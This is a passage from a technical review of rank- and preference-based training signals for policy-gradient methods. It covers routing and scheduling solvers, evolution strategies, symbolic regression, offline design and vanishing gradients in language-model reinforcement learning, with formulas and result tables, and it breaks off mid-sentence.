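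On a standard set of 80 job-shop problems, BOPO's average gap was 12.9% when the policy built one solution per problem. The same network had a gap of 14.5% when it learned by imitating its own best samples. On 100-city tours, BOPO reached a gap of 0.04% after 700 epochs, compared with 0.14% for POMO after 2,000. Both tour results use eight rotated or mirrored copies of each map at test time.

Liao and colleagues also changed one component at a time on a harder set of job-shop problems. Using all types of pairs, while keeping the total number constant, raised the gap from 13.3% to 14.1%. Keeping only the 16 best solutions raised it to 15.6%, probably because near-equal solutions provide little contrast. Xu and colleagues found something similar in routing, where local search helped by widening the difference between the winning and losing solutions.

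Removing the cost ratio had a smaller effect. With 512 sampled solutions per test problem, the gap rose from 12.9% to 13.2% on the harder set and by 0.1 percentage points on two others. Choosing which solutions to compare therefore seems to matter more in BOPO than measuring how much their costs differ.

### Weighting comparisons by the score difference

Zhang and colleagues give the size of the difference between solutions a larger role in their method, reward-weighted preference optimisation (RWPO). They study problems in which the policy must choose what to include, such as orienteering, where a traveller collects prizes from some of the places on a map without exceeding a distance limit. Solutions to these problems can differ widely in value, so a ranking alone discards more information than it would for nearly equal tours.

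RWPO gives the winning direction of each pair the weight

$$\omega = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{r(\tau_w)-r(\tau_l)}{\bar\Delta},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average score difference in the batch. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value for orienteering, a pair with an average difference has a weight of 1.5, and one with four times the average has a weight of 3. If all differences shrink together as the policy improves, the weights don't change. RWPO therefore avoids the uniform shrinkage that Pan and colleagues blame for slow learning.

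The version used in the main experiments also includes the losing direction, with a weight of 1. For each pair, training maximises

$$\omega \log \sigma(d) + \log \sigma(-d).$$

The first term raises $d$ and the second lowers it. They balance when the derivative is zero:

$$\omega\,[1-\sigma(d)] - \sigma(d) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{\omega}{1+\omega} \quad\text{and}\quad d = \log \omega.$$

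Since $d$ is $\alpha$ times the difference in log-probability, RWPO gives the policy a finite target for each pair, as IPO does, but RWPO's target grows with the score difference. The effect is the same as training Bradley-Terry on judges who disagree, with 60% favouring the winner of an average pair and 75% when the score difference is four times as large. For a tie, the target is equal probability, whereas training on plain comparisons ignores ties.

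The distance to the target depends on $\alpha$, which is 0.05, and on a length adjustment that divides each log-probability by the number of steps raised to the power 0.3. For two 30-step solutions with an average score difference, the winner must become about twice as probable as the loser at each step, or six billion times as probable overall. If the difference is a tenth of the average, the winner needs to become only 15 times as probable overall. The target therefore restrains training mainly when the two scores are close. With many pairs, the policy usually can't meet every target exactly, so the result is a compromise between them.

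### Success at the training size and failure beyond it

Zhang and colleagues trained policies on orienteering problems with 100 nodes, then applied them to larger ones without retraining. The table gives the shortfall in prizes relative to Compass, a conventional search program. A negative number means the policy collected more.

| Nodes | POMO | Plain comparisons | RWPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.05% | −0.38% | −0.46% |
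| 500 | 19.8% | 56.0% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 64.4% | 13.9% |
| 2,000 | 40.4% | 70.6% | 19.3% |

The policy trained on plain comparisons beat both POMO and Compass at 100 nodes, the size it was trained on, so it was not stuck there. Its collapse at 500 nodes is a failure to generalise, which better optimisation at the training size may not fix. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned this policy on solutions improved by local search, its result at 100 nodes improved from −0.38% to −0.45%, but its gap at 500 nodes grew to 58.5%.

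The training curves suggest a possible cause. At 100 nodes, the best solution in each group of samples was about equally good with plain comparisons and RWPO, but the average solution fluctuated under plain comparisons and was steady with RWPO, especially in the two-way version. Plain comparisons keep pushing the policy with constant strength on near-ties, which may prevent it from settling. If so, advantages that shrink for near-ties would be useful here.

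High entropy did not help on the larger problems either. At 500 and 1,000 nodes, the policy trained on plain comparisons kept spreading its probability over many next steps for much of each solution, but its solutions were the worst. RWPO's choices were more concentrated early on. The analysis is observational, as Zhang and colleagues note, so it doesn't show that high entropy caused the poor results. But it weakens the case for treating high entropy as a sign of useful exploration, as Pan and colleagues do for early training. On an unfamiliar problem, high entropy may just mean that the policy hasn't learned which next steps are good.

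The knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit, shows a similar collapse:

| Items | POMO | Plain comparisons | RWPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 0.04% | 15.3% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 42.9% | 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 9.0% | 55.6% | 2.9% |

POMO does best at 500 and 1,000 items, so RWPO's weighting isn't necessary for good generalisation. However, this POMO policy was a pre-trained model, and its training may have differed in other ways. RWPO's advantage also varied between problems. On a prize-collecting tour with uncertain prizes, RWPO was slightly worse than plain comparisons at 500 nodes (27.7% against 27.4%), but much better at 1,000.

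Comparisons do not always generalise badly. Pan and colleagues used TSPLIB, a public collection of tour problems with varied layouts, to test a network designed to generalise. Its average gap was 3.00% with comparisons and 3.08% with REINFORCE. On TSPLIB maps with 200 to 500 cities, Liao and colleagues report gaps of 10.4% for BOPO and 14.8% for POMO. The collapse may therefore be specific to problems that involve selection, or to the way Zhang and colleagues implemented plain comparisons. They describe that method with the Bradley-Terry function, so the results don't show whether the exponential function would generalise better.

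Further training at the target size of 500 nodes removed RWPO's shortfall, and the policy then collected 2.9% more than Compass. This training included a stage in which the policy imitated its own samples, with more weight on the better ones. The main results include no plain-comparison policy adapted in the same way, so they do not show whether plain comparisons can work when the policy trains on the larger problem.

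### Adding the difference inside the preference function

A larger score difference does not have to produce a larger update. Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *APO2CS*, use the difference in two places, and the two uses pull in opposite directions. They scale the score difference for each pair by the largest in the sample, which gives a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The loss for a pair is

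$$-(1+\gamma)\,\log \sigma(d + \beta\gamma).$$

The factor $1+\gamma$ gives a pair with a large difference up to twice the weight. But adding $\beta\gamma$ inside the sigmoid makes the policy appear to rank the pair better than it does, which reduces the update. The update weight, before multiplying by $\alpha$, is

$$(1+\gamma)\,[1-\sigma(d+\beta\gamma)].$$

Among pairs of equally probable solutions, a near-tie has a weight of 0.5. The pair with the largest difference has a weight of 0.54 if $\beta$ is 1, but only 0.09 if $\beta$ is 3. When $\beta$ is above about 1.1, the pair with the largest difference moves the policy less than a near-tie does. Pan and colleagues' optional margin has the opposite sign, so the winner needs a larger lead in probability over the loser.

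APO2CS also compares parts of solutions. It cuts each solution into segments of equal length and, at each position, favours the segment with the lower cost. This gives more frequent feedback, but a low-cost segment can leave a long journey for later. Training on segments alone gave a gap of 29.5% on 100-city tours.

| Training signal on 100-city tours | Gap |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions, winner and loser only | 0.59% |
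| Complete solutions, with score differences | 0.36% |
| Segments only | 29.50% |
| Complete solutions and segments, with score differences | 0.10% |

Yang and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that score differences provide better supervision. Their main results make this less convincing, because plain comparisons reached 0.17% without augmented test maps, better than the 0.36% from complete solutions with score differences. The weak result in the first row probably reflects different training or tuning, so the table can't show that score differences improve on well-tuned plain comparisons.

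Yang and colleagues' other experiment is close to the direct test of stalled training proposed earlier. They trained a policy with POMO for 500 epochs, then continued one copy with POMO and trained another with APO2CS. APO2CS produced shorter tours at 20, 50 and 100 cities. But the original policy probably wasn't stuck, because POMO kept improving well beyond 500 epochs in Pan and colleagues' runs. APO2CS also changes several parts of the training signal, so the shorter tours can't be attributed to comparisons alone.

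### Automated search for a loss

*AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write candidate losses as short programs instead of choosing a formula by hand. Each candidate combines a pair loss, which determines what the policy learns from a pair, with a weighting, which determines how much that pair counts relative to others from the same problem. The search first looks for the best pair loss with all pairs weighted equally, then keeps that loss and looks for a weighting.

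Before training with a candidate, AutoPref checks that the program runs and gives finite gradients, that swapping winner and loser reverses the direction of the update, and that changing the units of cost has little effect. It also rejects weightings that are nearly uniform. AutoPref then does two short training runs with each candidate that passes, one from random parameters and one from a partly trained policy, and scores the candidate by its average improvement over Pan and colleagues' loss. The second run makes it harder for a loss to score well just by learning quickly at the start.

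For 100-city tours, the search found a loss that still uses the logistic curve. Leaving out limits on extreme values, the loss for one pair is proportional to

$$-w \log \sigma\big(\alpha\,\Delta p\,(1-\beta q)\big), \qquad q = \frac{\Delta c}{1+\Delta c}, \qquad w = \frac{\Delta c}{m_c}\cdot\frac{|\Delta p|}{s_p}.$$

$\Delta p$ is the winner's log-probability minus the loser's, and $\Delta c$ is the loser's cost minus the winner's. $m_c$ measures the spread of costs in the sample, $s_p$ measures the spread of log-probabilities, and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A larger cost difference reduces the input to the logistic curve, whereas BOPO's cost ratio increases it. The separate weight $w$ rises with the cost difference, so a pair with a larger difference can have more influence overall without as extreme an input to the curve.

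The weight also rises when the policy strongly favours either solution. Because the logistic curve falls for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, the strongest updates go to confident mistakes with large costs. The search could have replaced the logistic curve but kept it, which is consistent with Pan and colleagues' plot for tours of this size.

Gu and colleagues then trained new policies with the losses the search had found, including at sizes the search had not used. The table shows some of the gaps. They are negative on flow-shop problems because the reference program had not found the best schedules.

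| Problem | Standard neural solver | Plain comparisons | BOPO | AutoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tours, 100 cities | 0.19% | 0.17% | 1.15% | 0.09% |
| Tours, 1,000 cities | 35.0% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 9.4% |
| Vehicle routing, 100 customers | 1.12% | 1.45% | 3.18% | 1.02% |
| Vehicle routing, 1,000 customers | 6.62% | 6.97% | 7.16% | 3.41% |
| Flow shop, 100 jobs | −1.08% | −1.39% | −1.40% | −1.72% |
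| Job shop, 15 jobs and 15 machines | 12.2% | 36.8% | 8.1% | 7.6% |

AutoPref had the lowest cost of the comparison-based methods in all twelve settings tested. Gu and colleagues treat Pan and colleagues' method, which allows either Bradley-Terry or the exponential function, as a single baseline, so these results don't show AutoPref's margin over each function separately.

The results for 1,000 cities differ from those of Zhang and colleagues because these policies trained at that larger size. Plain comparisons clearly beat POMO in these results, so they can help optimisation on large maps. On vehicle routing with 1,000 customers, however, POMO was slightly ahead.

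Gu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the loss separately. On 100-city tours, the new pair loss reduced the average length by 0.0039 and the new weighting reduced it by 0.0011. Together they reduced it by 0.0067, which is less than a tenth of one per cent. On flow-shop problems with 100 jobs, the pair loss saved 0.26 time units out of about 90, the weighting saved 0.20, and the combination saved 0.30.

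Part of AutoPref's advantage may come from tuning, since the search tailors a loss to each problem. The job-shop baselines also look unreliable. A method that imitates its own best samples had a gap of 55.5% with 15 jobs and 15 machines, whereas Liao and colleagues obtained 13.1% with the same network on standard problems of that size. With 50 jobs and 20 machines, the imitation method and plain comparisons have the same average finishing time, 3,112.68, which would be surprising for two separately trained policies.

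### Variation between implementations

Several papers report results for the same methods on 100-city tours, and comparing them shows how much the results depend on the implementation. Liao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues computed their figures using eight copies of each test map.

| Method | Pan and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
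| POMO | 0.15% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.13% |
| Plain comparisons | 0.07% | – | 0.17% | 0.15% |
| BOPO | – | 0.04% | 1.15% | 0.22% |

BOPO's gap is almost 30 times as large in one paper as in another. Plain comparisons beat POMO by 0.08 percentage points in Pan and colleagues' results and by about 0.01 in Gu and colleagues'. In Yang and colleagues' results POMO leads, but without the extra copies of each map plain comparisons lead by 0.17% to 0.43%. Differences in training length, batch size, tuning and testing can evidently outweigh a change of loss at this size. A single training curve for each preference function is therefore weak evidence that one is better, even for 100-city tours.

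## Ranks instead of scores in other search problems

Researchers replaced scores with ranks long before anyone trained routing policies on comparisons. Their findings come from other problems and code, so they don't depend on the routing implementations, whose results differ widely.

### Ranks in evolution strategies

Black-box optimisation looks for the input that gives a function its best value when a program can evaluate the function but not differentiate it. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) keeps a probability distribution over candidate solutions, often a normal distribution. At each step it draws a batch of candidates, computes each one's score (its fitness), and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. It computes the gradient with the REINFORCE formula for a policy with no input, then rescales it into a natural gradient. The method is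 therefore a policy gradient method, although its literature rarely uses the name.

Wierstra and colleagues don't use the fitness values directly. In a batch of $\lambda$ candidates, the $k$-th best receives the utility

$$u_k = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \log(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}+1) - \log k\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{\lambda}\max\big(0,\ \log(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}+1) - \log j\big)} - \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

A batch of six candidates with one outlier illustrates the effect:

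| Fitness | Fitness minus average | The same, divided by the standard deviation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 19 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 18 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 17 | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.40 | −0.17 |
| −100 | −90 | −2.23 | −0.17 |

With raw fitness, the outlier dominates the update and the other five candidates get nearly the same weight. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks every number by the same factor, so the imbalance remains. With utilities, the best candidate gets more than three times the weight of the second, and the outlier counts no more than the fourth. Changing −100 to 5 would not change the last column.

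*Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that extreme fitness values can distort the gradient enough to cause premature convergence, and reports that rank-based functions worked best on various problems. Wierstra and colleagues found that performance did not depend much on the formula as long as it used ranks, and they mention a utility that rises linearly with rank as an alternative. Apart from scale and a constant, this linear utility equals the wins minus losses that the exponential preference function produces.

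Using ranks instead of scores is still common. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) describes linear ranks and standardised scores as two ways to control the size of the update. Ranks also make the search invariant to every increasing transformation of the objective, which standardised scores do not.

### What invariance guarantees

Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, treat this invariance as a design principle. Replacing a function $f$ with $f^3$, or with any other strictly increasing transformation, doesn't change the order of the candidates, so a rank-based search takes the same steps given the same random draws. If it works well on one function, it works equally well on every function that orders the candidates the same way. A tour-building policy trained on ranks would learn the same thing from tour length, its square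 or its logarithm.

Earlier researchers had derived their updates from the average fitness and then substituted ranks as a practical fix. Ollivier and colleagues put the ranks into the objective itself. They replace each value by $w(q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the current distribution produces something better and $w$ is a non-increasing function. With $N$ samples, the weight of sample $i$ is

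$$\hat w_i = \frac{1}{N}\,w\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{rk}_i + 1/2}{N}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{rk}_i$ is the number of samples that beat it. They prove that, as $N$ grows, the sampled update approaches the natural gradient of the average of $w(q)$, with the ranks held fixed during each step.

If $w$ is 1 for the best half of the distribution and 0 for the rest, the median solution improves over time. Ollivier and colleagues prove this for continuous time, and *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2012) extends it to any function and any step size up to 1. The guarantee covers only the chosen quantile, so the average can still get worse.

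Steady improvement also doesn't ensure that the search finds the best solution. Ollivier and colleagues note that one method in their family, which uses a step size of 1, is known to lose diversity too early. On a test function with many local optima, most of Wierstra and colleagues' runs got stuck in one, even though they used ranks. Restarting the search solved the problem. With one restart schedule, the search reliably found the optimum within 300,000 evaluations, although each run took longer to succeed.

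Using ranks instead of scores also doesn't remove the local optimum in the earlier example with the actions left, middle and right. At $\theta = 1$, training on wins minus losses still increases $\theta$, so the policy moves towards right, the second-best action, as it did with scores.

### Scoring a policy against its own recent results

In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) applied ranks to bin packing, in which a program places a set of boxes in the smallest possible bin. They wanted to reproduce an advantage of self-play in games such as chess, where the opponent improves along with the player. A packing problem has no opponent, so they compared each result with the policy's own recent ones.

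A packing scores 1 if its bin is as small as an ideal cube holding the same volume, and less if the bin is larger. The program stores the last 250 scores and uses a chosen percentile of them as a threshold. A packing that scores above the threshold receives a reward of +1, and one that scores below it receives −1. A packing that ties with the threshold receives +1 or −1 at random, because always rewarding ties would let the policy get the full reward without improving. A perfect packing always receives +1, even if it ties.

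This method trains the policy with a tree search instead of a policy gradient. The search runs 300 simulations per move, and the network learns to imitate the moves it selects. The network also learns to predict the reward, and these predictions guide later searches. Ranks therefore affect the policy indirectly, by changing which moves the search selects.

Laterre and colleagues trained the same system on unranked scores as a control. The table gives the average scores of the trained networks without tree search:

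| Training reward | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked score | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

In three dimensions, every threshold clearly beat the unranked score. In two dimensions, ranks made little difference, and the 75th percentile did worse than no ranking, although it had given the best results during training, when the tree search was active.

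Laterre and colleagues suggest that unranked scores make it hard to tell an optimal packing from a nearly optimal one. In small two-dimensional problems, the best score is 1.00 and the next is 0.96. Ranking can turn that 0.04 gap into the full difference between +1 and −1. This may explain the faster training, but the explanation should apply in two dimensions, and that is where the networks tested without search gained least.

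The threshold in this design comes from different problems, so an excellent packing of awkward boxes can receive −1 when a careless packing of easy ones receives +1. Comparing solutions to the same problem avoids this. Laterre and colleagues acknowledge that using different problems adds considerable noise. They tried solving each problem several times to make results comparable, but saw no improvement, probably because their problems were about equally hard.

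### Training on the top fraction

Symbolic regression looks for a formula that fits a set of data points. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, trained a network to write formulas one symbol at a time. A formula's reward is $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is its normalised error on the data, so a perfect fit earns 1. A user needs only one correct formula, but REINFORCE raises the average reward of all samples. Petersen and colleagues instead maximise the average reward of the best fraction $\varepsilon$ of samples. Their risk-seeking policy gradient is

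$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{risk}} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \ge R_\varepsilon} (R_i - R_\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $R_\varepsilon$ is the reward at the cut-off for the top fraction. Rank decides which samples count, but among those the size of the reward still sets the weight.

In the earlier plateau example, A, B and C had scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the cut-off is 0.9, so B's advantage is zero and A's is 0.1. Whenever A appears in a sample, its probability rises and B's falls. The cut-off serves the same purpose as the well-placed baseline that Chung and colleagues could choose only by knowing the top two scores.

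Petersen and colleagues tested the method on 12 standard formulas, with 100 runs per formula and two million candidate formulas per run. They counted a run as a success only if it recovered the exact formula. The standard policy gradient used the same network and the same restrictions on formulas, and had the same number of settings to tune.

| Target | Risk-seeking | Standard policy gradient | Imitating the best samples so far |
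|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3+x^2+x$ | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| $x^5+x^4+x^3+x^2+x$ | 100% | 4% | 86% |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 96% | 5% | 21% |
| $\sin(x)+\sin(x+x^2)$ | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Average of all 12 | 83.6% | 46.7% | 75.2% |

On the square-root problem, the standard gradient finished with a higher average reward than the risk-seeking one, even though it rarely found the formula. The standard policy had converged prematurely on formulas that fitted fairly well. Its objective does not explain the failure, because the exact formula earns the maximum reward and a policy that always wrote it would have the highest possible average.

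Imitating the best samples also did much better than the standard gradient, so a large part of the benefit seems to come from concentrating on the best results. But when scores are noisy, imitation can keep copying a sample that was merely lucky. When Petersen and colleagues added random noise to the reward on one formula, imitation became unreliable while the risk-seeking gradient remained stable. They also found that removing any one component of their method was not catastrophic, but removing some combinations greatly reduced the recovery rate.

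Because the method ignores the lower samples, training in the three-action example stops once A has 5% of the probability. At that point the cut-off rises to 1 and every remaining advantage is zero, even though the policy may still choose B most of the time. This is fine for someone who will draw many samples and keep the best, but it would be a poor way to train a policy that gets only one attempt. The method is still used in its original field. *Reinforcement Learning Based Symbolic Regression for Load Modeling* (2025) applies it to models of electricity demand.

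### Learned scores trained to rank

All these searches used exact scores. In offline design, a program has only a fixed set of past designs and their measured scores, and can't test new ones during the search. The usual approach is to train a surrogate, a model that predicts a design's score, and search for the design with the highest prediction. The search tends to settle on designs whose quality the surrogate overestimates, which is over-optimisation of a learned score whether or not the search uses a policy gradient.

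In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) argue that surrogates should learn to order designs instead of predicting their values. If a surrogate's score is an increasing function of the true score, the same design maximises both, no matter how inaccurate its predicted values are. The invariance argument for evolution strategies rests on the same fact.

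To test the idea, they trained five kinds of surrogate on five design problems and checked the models on good designs withheld from training. Lower squared error did not go with better final designs, with an average correlation of about −0.1. A measure of how well the surrogate picked out the top designs did better, but its average correlation was still weak at 0.26 and was slightly negative on one problem.

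They then replaced squared error with a ranking loss, ListNet, in several existing methods. In the table, a score of 1 matches the best in a larger hidden dataset. The first task is to design the body shape of a walking robot called Ant, and the second is to design a superconducting material. The best designs available for training scored 0.565 on the first task and 0.400 on the second.

| Search method | Ant, squared error | Ant, ListNet | Superconductor, squared error | Superconductor, ListNet |
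|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the design | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.510 | 0.521 |
| REINFORCE | 0.248 | 0.318 | 0.478 | 0.501 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.382 | 0.509 |
| CMA-ES, a rank-based evolution strategy | 1.712 | 1.923 | 0.463 | 0.486 |

On Ant, both gradient ascent and REINFORCE produced designs much worse than one already in the dataset. Gradient ascent changes the design directly and has no policy, so the failure isn't specific to policy gradients. The ranking loss helped both methods slightly, but their results were still poor. CMA-ES did far better on Ant, but its results varied widely between runs. On another robot, D'Kitty, it scored 0.725, below the 0.884 of a design already in the dataset, so using ranks in the search doesn't reliably protect against an inaccurate surrogate.

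Tan and colleagues' complete method scored 0.949 on Ant with ListNet, and its two versions had the best average ranks among 22 methods. ListNet alone raised the score of plain gradient ascent only from 0.273 to 0.280, so most of the complete method's gain must come from something else, such as how they build training lists of 1,000 designs or the search settings.

"Ranking" is also a loose description of the two losses that worked best, because both use the scores' magnitudes as well as their order. ListNet turns the true scores into softmax probabilities, so a larger score difference gives a larger target difference. The runner-up, RankCosine, compares the true and predicted scores by the angle between them as vectors. Tan and colleagues also tried RankNet (the Bradley-Terry loss) and ListMLE (the Plackett-Luce loss), which use only the order and had worse average placings. Discarding magnitude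 entirely seems to have hurt performance in this setting, as it did in orienteering, where RWPO generalised better than plain comparisons.

One of their arguments for ranking is that it is less sensitive to outliers. They fitted straight lines to four measurements of a rising curve, (1, 1), (1.9, 3.7), (2.1, 4.5) and (2, −12), the last of which was corrupted. Squared error gave a falling line and RankCosine a rising one. In larger tests with heavy noise, RankCosine again gave rising lines, while squared error usually gave falling ones.

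The mathematics doesn't support crediting RankCosine for the positive slopes. Among all straight lines, the least-squares line makes the smallest angle with the data, so a fully trained RankCosine line would slope downward too. The slopes are probably positive because training was unfinished, since 1,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 can't move a slope very far. Unlike RankCosine, a loss that uses only order resists this outlier. Four of the six pairs of points rise from left to right, and fitting a line to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss gives a positive slope.

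Using ranks instead of scores can't correct a surrogate that ranks the wrong designs highest. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) develop a theory based on separating nearly optimal designs from the rest, and identify conditions under which no offline method can avoid over-optimistic predictions. A fixed dataset may contain too little information about the region where the search ends up.

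### Molecules that exploit a docking score

Drug designers face a similar problem with docking programs, which estimate how tightly a molecule would bind to a protein. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) used Saturn, a molecule generator trained by reinforcement learning, to optimise only the docking score for one protein. The molecules it found had excellent scores but were fatty compounds that the paper calls unreasonable. The experiment was a single run, meant to show how easy the score is to exploit.

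Other kinds of generator seem to have the same problem. The paper points to the low drug-likeness (on a scale from 0 to 1) of the best molecules from three other methods given the same task. The average was about 0.32 for a genetic algorithm, which uses no policy gradient, and about 0.22 and 0.23 for two generative flow networks. These figures suggest exploitation but don't prove it, because drug-likeness was not part of the task and nobody measured whether the molecules really bind.

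Ranking the docking scores would not have helped. The fatty molecules come first whether the generator sees their scores or only their order.

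## Language models that stop improving during reinforcement learning

A language model can also stop improving on the score it is trained to maximise, even when nothing is wrong with that score. Unlike a routing policy, it starts from a pre-trained network that already strongly favours some outputs over others, so what the starting model tends to write strongly affects what reinforcement learning can improve.

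### When all the samples score alike

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient for an input almost vanishes if the policy's outputs for that input all earn nearly the same reward. For rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J(x) \rVert \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\mathrm{SD}(x)^{2/3}.$$

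Here $L$ is the output length, $\gamma(x)$ measures how strongly the network's logits respond to changes in its parameters, and $\mathrm{SD}(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's outputs. The average reward does not appear in the formula, so the gradient can vanish when every output is equally bad.

A tabular policy shows why improvement can stall. Suppose one answer is right and scores 1, all others score 0, and the policy gives the right answer probability $p$. The right answer's advantage is $1-p$, so the gradient with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which is also the variance of the reward. When $p$ is tiny, the gradient is tiny too, even if the policy is far from deterministic. For example, a policy that spreads its probability over thousands of wrong answers has high entropy but almost no variance in reward.

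The bound also covers networks with shared parameters, and a similar bound holds for PPO. As in routing, Adam can't correct the resulting imbalance between inputs.

Razin and colleagues ran PPO on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, both small by current standards. Three of the datasets contained many inputs whose rewards had a low average and almost no spread. One of these was NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about a passage. The pre-trained model often continued the passage instead. Across the training inputs, the correlation between the initial spread in reward and the change in reward was 0.48 with reinforcement learning and 0.05 with supervised training.

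Poor sampling could also explain this pattern, so Razin and colleagues built classification tasks small enough for the gradient to be calculated exactly. They first trained a network to spread its probability over several labels for each example. They then rewarded only one label per example, and for some examples it was not one of the earlier labels. On those examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training of the same network succeeded quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time required grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{SD}^2$ for reinforcement learning, but only as $\log(1/\mathrm{SD})$ for supervised training. Ignoring constants, a standard deviation of 0.001 gives values of one million for reinforcement learning and about seven for supervised training.

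These results point to a plateau. Common ways of encouraging exploration did not help on NarrativeQA:

| Training | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| PPO with default settings | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate (best of three) | 0.053 |
| Higher sampling temperature (best of three) | 0.077 |
| Entropy bonus (best of three) | 0.080 |
| Supervised training first, then PPO | 0.537 |

A temperature above 1 makes sampling more random, but in a space as large as all possible texts, this mostly produces other bad answers. A short supervised phase, using 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, was enough to bring the final reward to 96% of what the full phase gave. Training on labelled answers raised the reward directly and also made the later reinforcement learning more effective. PPO added roughly 5 to 18 times as much reward after a supervised phase as without one.

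### An accurate reward model can slow training

The same mathematics applies when the reward comes from a reward model. Researchers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of output pairs that the model puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time $t$ for the average reward to rise by a fixed amount satisfies

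$$t \;\ge\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\, r(x,\tau)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the learned reward, and $c$ depends on the size of the improvement, the output length, the KL penalty and the network. The bound covers the true reward as well as the learned one. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps. A small gradient at the start would not be enough for the proof, because the gradient might grow quickly, so they also show that the higher derivatives are small.

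Suppose a policy writes replies A, B and C each about a third of the time, and almost never writes D, which is nonsense. One reward model ranks all four correctly. Another gets three of the six pairs wrong, so it is no more accurate than chance.

| | A | B | C | D | Accuracy | Variance under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | – | 0.107 |
| Accurate model | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 100% | 0.00007 |
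| Inaccurate model | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.187 |

Nearly all of the accurate model's range separates nonsense from everything else, a distinction that matters little for this policy. It gives the three common replies almost the same score. The inaccurate model misplaces B, C and D but scores A clearly higher than the others. In a tabular policy, true quality at first rises 40 times as fast with the inaccurate model. The inaccurate model's variance is 2,800 times as large, so the theorem's lower bound on the time is 14 times as long for the accurate model.

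The effect depends on the training method and the policy. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs and so needs only their order. A different starting policy might write D often, and the accurate reward model would then give a strong signal.

In the main experiment, the researchers started from Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of true human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's outputs and outputs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores while preserving their order. After putting all the scores on the same scale, they trained the policy with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE whose baseline for each output is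 the average score of the other samples.

| Training reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly,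 so the negative figure is weak evidence about accuracy in general. Over longer training, using an inaccurate reward model also risks over-optimisation.

Training on comparisons would remove the particular handicap of the compressed model, since it orders every pair the same way as ArmoRM.

### Groups of checked answers

Mathematics and programming tasks often have exact scores, because a program can check the final answer or run tests. For these tasks many developers use GRPO, the method that did worse than POMO in the routing experiments. It samples a group of $K$ answers to each prompt and, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, set out, gives answer $i$ the advantage

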